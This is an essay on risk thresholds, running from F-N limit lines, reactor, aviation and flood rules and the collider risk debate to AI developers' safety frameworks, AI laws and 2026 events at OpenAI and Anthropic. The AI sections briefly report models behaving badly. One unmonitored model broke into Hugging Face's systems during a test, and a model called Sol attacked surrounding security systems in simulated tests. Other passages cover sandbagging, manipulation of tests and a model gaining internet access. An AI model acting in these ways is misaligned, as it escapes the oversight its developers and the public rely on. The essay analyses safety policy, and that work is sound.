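Limit lines have another weakness even when they cover accidents of every size. They can fail a site that causes fewer expected deaths than one they pass, because the result depends only on the point where a site's curve comes closest to the line. Suppose accidents that kill N or more people may happen at most 1/N times a year. A site whose only accidents kill exactly 10 people and happen every nine years would fail with about 1.1 expected deaths a year, while a site whose curve follows the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths would pass with about 7.5.

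The result can also depend on how sites are grouped. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, imagine one site with an accident that kills 10 people every ten years and another with an accident that kills 100 every hundred years. Each site just meets a limit of 1/N per year on the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. If the two are judged together against a limit twice as high, their combined frequency reaches at most 55% of the limit.

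Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, recommend minimising average harm instead, and define harm broadly enough to give large accidents extra weight. That rule is more consistent, but with an alpha of 0.7 the average depends mainly on the ceiling, whereas a regulator can at least compare an F-N curve with the record in the range where accidents have happened.

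### Reactors, aircraft and floods

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, adopted in 1986, an average person living near a reactor should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. To apply the goals, the commission's staff use benchmarks of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. If 400 reactors worldwide just met the core damage benchmark, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years. Past risk assessments have tended to predict fewer accidents than happened.

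A limit on individual risk does not limit the total number of deaths. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a one in 100,000 chance each year of a fatal technical failure. If 1,000 people buy it, the fault causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and if ten million do, it causes 100. A limit per user or per use of a general-purpose technology would also leave the total harm unlimited.

In aviation, European and American rules require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The guidance starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributes a tenth of those to system failures, and divides the result among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures. The target is the same for small and large airliners, which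 works reasonably well because the number of seats limits the deaths on board.

Dutch flood protection combines limits on individual and group risk. Since 2017, the Netherlands has set a tolerable probability of failure for its main flood defences. In the textbook's example, a resident's risk of drowning should be no more than one in 100,000 a year. If a flood would kill a tenth of the people in an area, that area is allowed to flood at most once in 10,000 years on average. The example's group limit, which has a slope of 2, is stricter than the individual limit when a flood would kill more than about 33 people. It allows a flood that would kill 1,000 people about once in nine million years, a period far longer than any record of floods covers.

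### Expected deaths from a collider

If we extend these lines to an accident that kills six billion people, the British limit with a slope of 1 becomes about one in 600 billion a year, and the Dutch limit for industrial sites becomes about 3 × 10^−23 a year.

In 1999, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator in New York State, might produce a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists calculated upper bounds on the risk. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, so the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars limit how dangerous such collisions can be.

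Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that these bounds were not small enough. One group's main bound was two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. With a world population of six billion, that allows up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

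Kent then compares the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which limits the chance of killing about five people to one in a million a year. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, as on a limit line with a slope of 1, the limit for killing everyone is about 10^−15 a year. Counting future generations lowers it to about 10^−22.

Kent argues that one risk does not justify adding another that we could avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. The same objection applies to the common argument that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion a year.

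The critique shows that the bounds alone were not reassuring, and one group withdrew its claim that they left a comfortable margin. It does not show that the collider was dangerous. An upper bound on the risk is not an estimate of it, as Kent stresses, and the theoretical arguments suggested that the true risk was zero.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A reported probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula:

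P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report on the risk of a catastrophe can estimate only how likely the catastrophe is if the report's own argument is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

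*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Even with a figure that small, the overall chance would still be about one in a million after the same allowance for error.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

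The safety case for RHIC also had a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the collisions are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected upper bound on the risk was below one in a trillion a year, which supported the conclusion that the original argument had failed to establish.

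The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. If this chance is one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw hardly matters. Ord and colleagues accept that this number is the hardest to estimate. They also argue that their method wouldn't forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, because no plausible mechanism connects a pencil to a catastrophe and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. The formula gives good reason to distrust very small probabilities but doesn't provide better estimates.

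The same problem affects ordinary limits. Suppose an analysis finds that a Dutch chemical plant just meets the guide value of one in a billion a year for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths. If one in 1,000 such analyses is badly wrong, and the true frequency in those cases is one in 10,000 a year, the overall frequency is about one in ten million a year, 100 times the guide value. No analysis with that error rate could show that the plant complies.

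One remedy is to use several arguments that do not share assumptions. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, RHIC's more powerful successor at CERN, used three arguments against dangerous black holes, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Such arguments often rely on some of the same physics, so the real chance that they all fail is higher.

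Regulators have also tried to make safety depend less on estimates of very small probabilities. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a 1978 Canadian proposal under which a reactor's designers could not assume that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed, however reliable they believed it to be. Aviation rules similarly require aircraft to be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability of that failure.

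Another check is to test a model's predictions about smaller, more common accidents, as Ord and colleagues recommend. If a model predicts one ten-death accident per century and three happen in a decade, the model is probably wrong. As with the curves fitted to battle deaths, passing the test is only weak evidence that the model is right about much larger accidents.

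## The safety thresholds of AI developers and AI laws

Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors limit how often an accident of a given size may happen. AI developers mostly don't limit either the size or the frequency of accidents. Their safety policies list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Some recent laws define a catastrophe by the number of deaths and the dollar value of the damage, but those figures determine which risks a company must assess and disclose, not how much risk it may take.

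### What triggers action

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few experts able to design new weapons of this kind. The other two thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research.

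Anthropic uses the word "catastrophe" in its plain meaning, without attaching a number, and gives threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Its threshold for new weapons comes closest to a measure, as it covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The pandemic caused about seven million recorded deaths, and estimates based on excess deaths are two to four times as high.

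OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It defines two levels of capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too.

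Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Some levels in version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) depend on whether a model adds to expected harm on a severe scale. That is close to a measure of risk, but Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "severe". Internal councils review the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

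California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, an AI must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The largest developers must publish how they assess such risks.

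New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition and a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed it that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, sets no numerical threshold for deaths or damage from the "systemic" risks it covers. Companies that sign it set their own risk tiers and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

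| Policy or law | What it applies to | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Abilities in weapons, sabotage and automated research | No number; COVID-19 or worse for new weapons |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High or Critical ability in three areas | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Critical capability levels | "Severe", without a number |
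| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Models of similar size | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | No number |

None of them contains a maximum acceptable probability.

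OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion. The company's own definition is "thousands" of deaths or "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If those mean at least 2,000 deaths and at least $200 billion, the company's own thresholds are 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. Both definitions give deaths more weight than the nuclear loss data did. At the $6 million per death used in that data, 50 deaths come to $300 million, well below California's $1 billion threshold.

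### What a capability threshold leaves out

The harm people do with a model depends on how many try to cause harm, how often the safeguards fail, how often an attempt then succeeds, and how much damage a successful attempt does. A capability threshold mainly concerns the chance of success.

Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of making a working weapon from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. If 1,000 people try each year, successes rise from one a century to one a year. If the developer vets its users so carefully that only ten people try each year, successes stay at one a century. The model crosses the same threshold in both cases, and the threshold doesn't distinguish a weapon that would kill five people from one that would kill five million.

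Developers still have a good reason to base their thresholds on capability, because they can test it before release, whereas nobody knows how many people would try to misuse a model. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. This seems the right order. But the published policies mostly omit the first step, so outsiders can't check whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

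OpenAI's two levels roughly separate the frequency of biological attacks from their severity. OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks using known biological agents, and Critical with new agents that could kill millions. The distinction is useful for heavy-tailed harm, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much more frequent the attacks would be.

Some thresholds also cover abilities that could make several safeguards fail together. OpenAI warns that a model that can hack past monitoring and isolation could undermine the company's ability to deal with every other risk. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its research threshold, since faster AI progress could bring all the other dangers sooner. An estimate that treats the risks as independent would therefore underestimate how heavy the tail is.

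Harm that builds up slowly mostly falls outside these rules. OpenAI tracks a risk only if its severe effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and California's definition requires a single incident. Leaded petrol would not have met California's definition because its harm did not come from a single incident, yet phasing it out prevents more than a million deaths a year.

### What a heavy tail would change

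If the tail is heavy, most of the expected harm can come from incidents far above the legal threshold. Suppose AI incidents that kill at least 50 people follow a power law with an alpha of 0.7 and a ceiling of eight billion deaths. About 96% of these incidents would kill fewer than 5,000 people each, but together they would account for less than 1% of the expected deaths. The average incident would kill about 48,000 people. If alpha were 2, the average would be 100 deaths.

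A company that reports only its chance of causing an incident above the floor therefore leaves out most of the information needed to estimate expected harm. It could instead estimate its yearly chance of contributing to incidents with at least 50, 5,000, 500,000 and 50 million deaths, which would give a rough F-N curve. Like the two systems that both met a limit at 1,000 deaths, two companies with the same chance at 50 deaths could have very different chances at 50 million.

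The upper points would be guesses, and some companies might give ranges covering several powers of ten. But a regulator would learn more from a wide range than from a statement that the risk is low. The regulator could also see whether two experts disagree about ordinary incidents or only about extreme ones.

By the same reasoning, a safeguard that prevents most incidents may prevent very little harm. The next table uses the power law with an alpha of 0.7.

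| Safeguard | Incidents prevented | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Stops nine in ten incidents of every size | 90% | 90% |
| Stops nine in ten incidents that would kill fewer than 5,000 | 86% | Under 1% |
| Stops none, but limits each to 10,000 deaths | 0% | 98.5% |

If skilled attackers cause the worst incidents, a filter that stops unskilled ones could resemble the middle row. The nuclear data follow this pattern: accidents became rarer, but the tail did not get lighter. Refusing dangerous requests and vetting users mainly make incidents less frequent. Many of the measures that limit severity, such as vaccines and backup systems for hospitals, are outside a developer's control, but developers can use monitoring to interrupt a cyberattack early.

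Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show how a developer might estimate frequency and severity separately. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps, and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. They then combined the estimates by simulation. Experts, and language models imitating experts, supplied the inputs by judging what a given benchmark score would mean for real attacks. These inputs are too uncertain to estimate a tail exponent from, but the method makes each assumption visible.

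A heavy tail also makes it dangerous to wait for an accident before acting. The developers' policies handle this well because capability thresholds, unlike rules based on past losses, can take effect before anyone has misused a model. OpenAI also accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

### What tests can establish

If a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. A model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every trial, because 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

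It would take about three billion trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in a billion uses. The record of actual catastrophes is even less informative, because ten years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%. Trials without a failure also don't show how severe a failure would be, no matter how many there are.

The formula also works only if the trials resemble real use. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and OpenAI has a research category for "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under evaluation. Attackers search for the requests most likely to work, so a random sample of requests could underestimate the failure rate.

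In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a query would produce a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny, instead of only recording whether it did. They then study how the highest probability in a sample grows with the number of queries.

Their method uses extreme-value theory, which Roodman also used for solar storms. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. They found that the upper tail of these scores is roughly exponential, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by the same amount and divides −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor.

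For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in 10^12 chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10^9 chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 12 to 9, with a tenfold increase in queries. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it reaches about 3.8 at a million queries, so the riskiest of those has about a one in 6,300 chance. Someone who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the instructions.

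Erik Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for behaviours such as helping with chemical synthesis and seeking power, and could predict them for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used. Their method improves on counting failures, but it is still extrapolation and depends on users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers. It also forecasts how often a model misbehaves rather than how much harm results, so it can't show whether that harm has a heavy tail.

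### Why developers avoid numerical limits

Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Its main practical reason is that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests and safeguards will be adequate. It admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge.

Another reason is that nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, as Koessler and colleagues also say. If a company had to show a risk below one in a million, it could choose assumptions that gave one in ten million, and the chance that its analysis was wrong would be far larger than either number. This is a good argument against a strict risk limit, but a poor one against publishing estimates. A company that calls a risk acceptable has already implicitly judged how large it is, and others can criticise that judgement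 only if the company publishes it.

Competition is a separate problem. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

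Critics regard this as a broken promise. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some now think that such commitments are worthless. Earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones, but it was easy to think that Anthropic's were binding. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

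The argument from competition is strongest when a pause would hand the lead to someone worse. But if every developer compares itself with the others, they can all accept a risk that none would accept alone. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is about 4.9%, and each could say that stopping would lower it only to 3.9%. Kent makes a similar objection, that one risk doesn't justify adding another. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and its own safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's.

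Safety cases are a possible compromise between a numerical limit and an unexplained judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case can include probabilities, but it also has to justify them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documents for every large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

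*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the procedure requires someone from another team to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then each have a veto, and training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. The dissenting report is the most useful part for heavy-tailed risks, where a flaw in the argument can matter more than the probability it arrives at. Several vetoes add less protection than they seem to if all the reviewers rely on the same evidence and work for the same company.

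### OpenAI's first "Critical" rating

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. During a recent test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A basic weakness of capability thresholds is that a developer who underestimates a model also applies safeguards that are too weak.

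A different model, Astra, then did unexpectedly well in cybersecurity tests. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI acted before it had proof or there had been an accident involving Astra, as a developer should if the potential harms are heavy-tailed.

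OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. When the monitoring raised the most serious kind of alert, staff had to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise its framework to cover training and deployment together.

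Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm can spread. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed millions of computers. OpenAI has since shortened the final step. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, reports that the company can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents strong evidence of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws.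 Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence that the remaining risk was acceptable is harder to assess. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. Tricks therefore worked about a fifth as often on Astra, but if each of ten attempts independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. The chance of getting real help with an attack is lower because OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, but how much lower depends on whether the same trick can defeat several layers.

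OpenAI also put Astra in simulated tests where it could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but if there were 100 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without giving a probability. It limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, initially to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Extra caution therefore had a downside, but OpenAI published no estimates that would let outsiders weigh it against the harm avoided.

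Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it strengthened its safeguards while deciding on Astra's rating, restarted its large training run on 28 August, and announced four days later that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The new controls may well have justified this, but OpenAI decided what the standard required and whether it had met it, largely in the same few weeks.

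The threshold changed what OpenAI did, at considerable expense, but the new controls were not perfect. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusual because a forecast is enough to cross it. The threshold applies if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It also applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest extended rate seen before AI contributed significantly to research, and AI's contribution plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

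Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together used to give a ninefold improvement each year, doubling the rate gives an 81-fold improvement a year. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant this rather than doubling each researcher's output, which might speed up progress by much less.

Anthropic had found its previous research threshold increasingly hard to apply. In February 2026, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this judgment required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of models, which METR considered weak because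 of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

By November, METR had access to internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. Five days later, in an amendment to its share-sale filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns abilities overall.

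Acting on a forecast makes sense if waiting for proof could leave too little time to respond, but it also makes the decision harder to check. The published assessment leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but without that evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

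Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. If the public version of a risk report on such models leaves out information needed to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer now has to examine the report. Anthropic also plans stronger security, complete records of critical development work and more systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It has promised to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.
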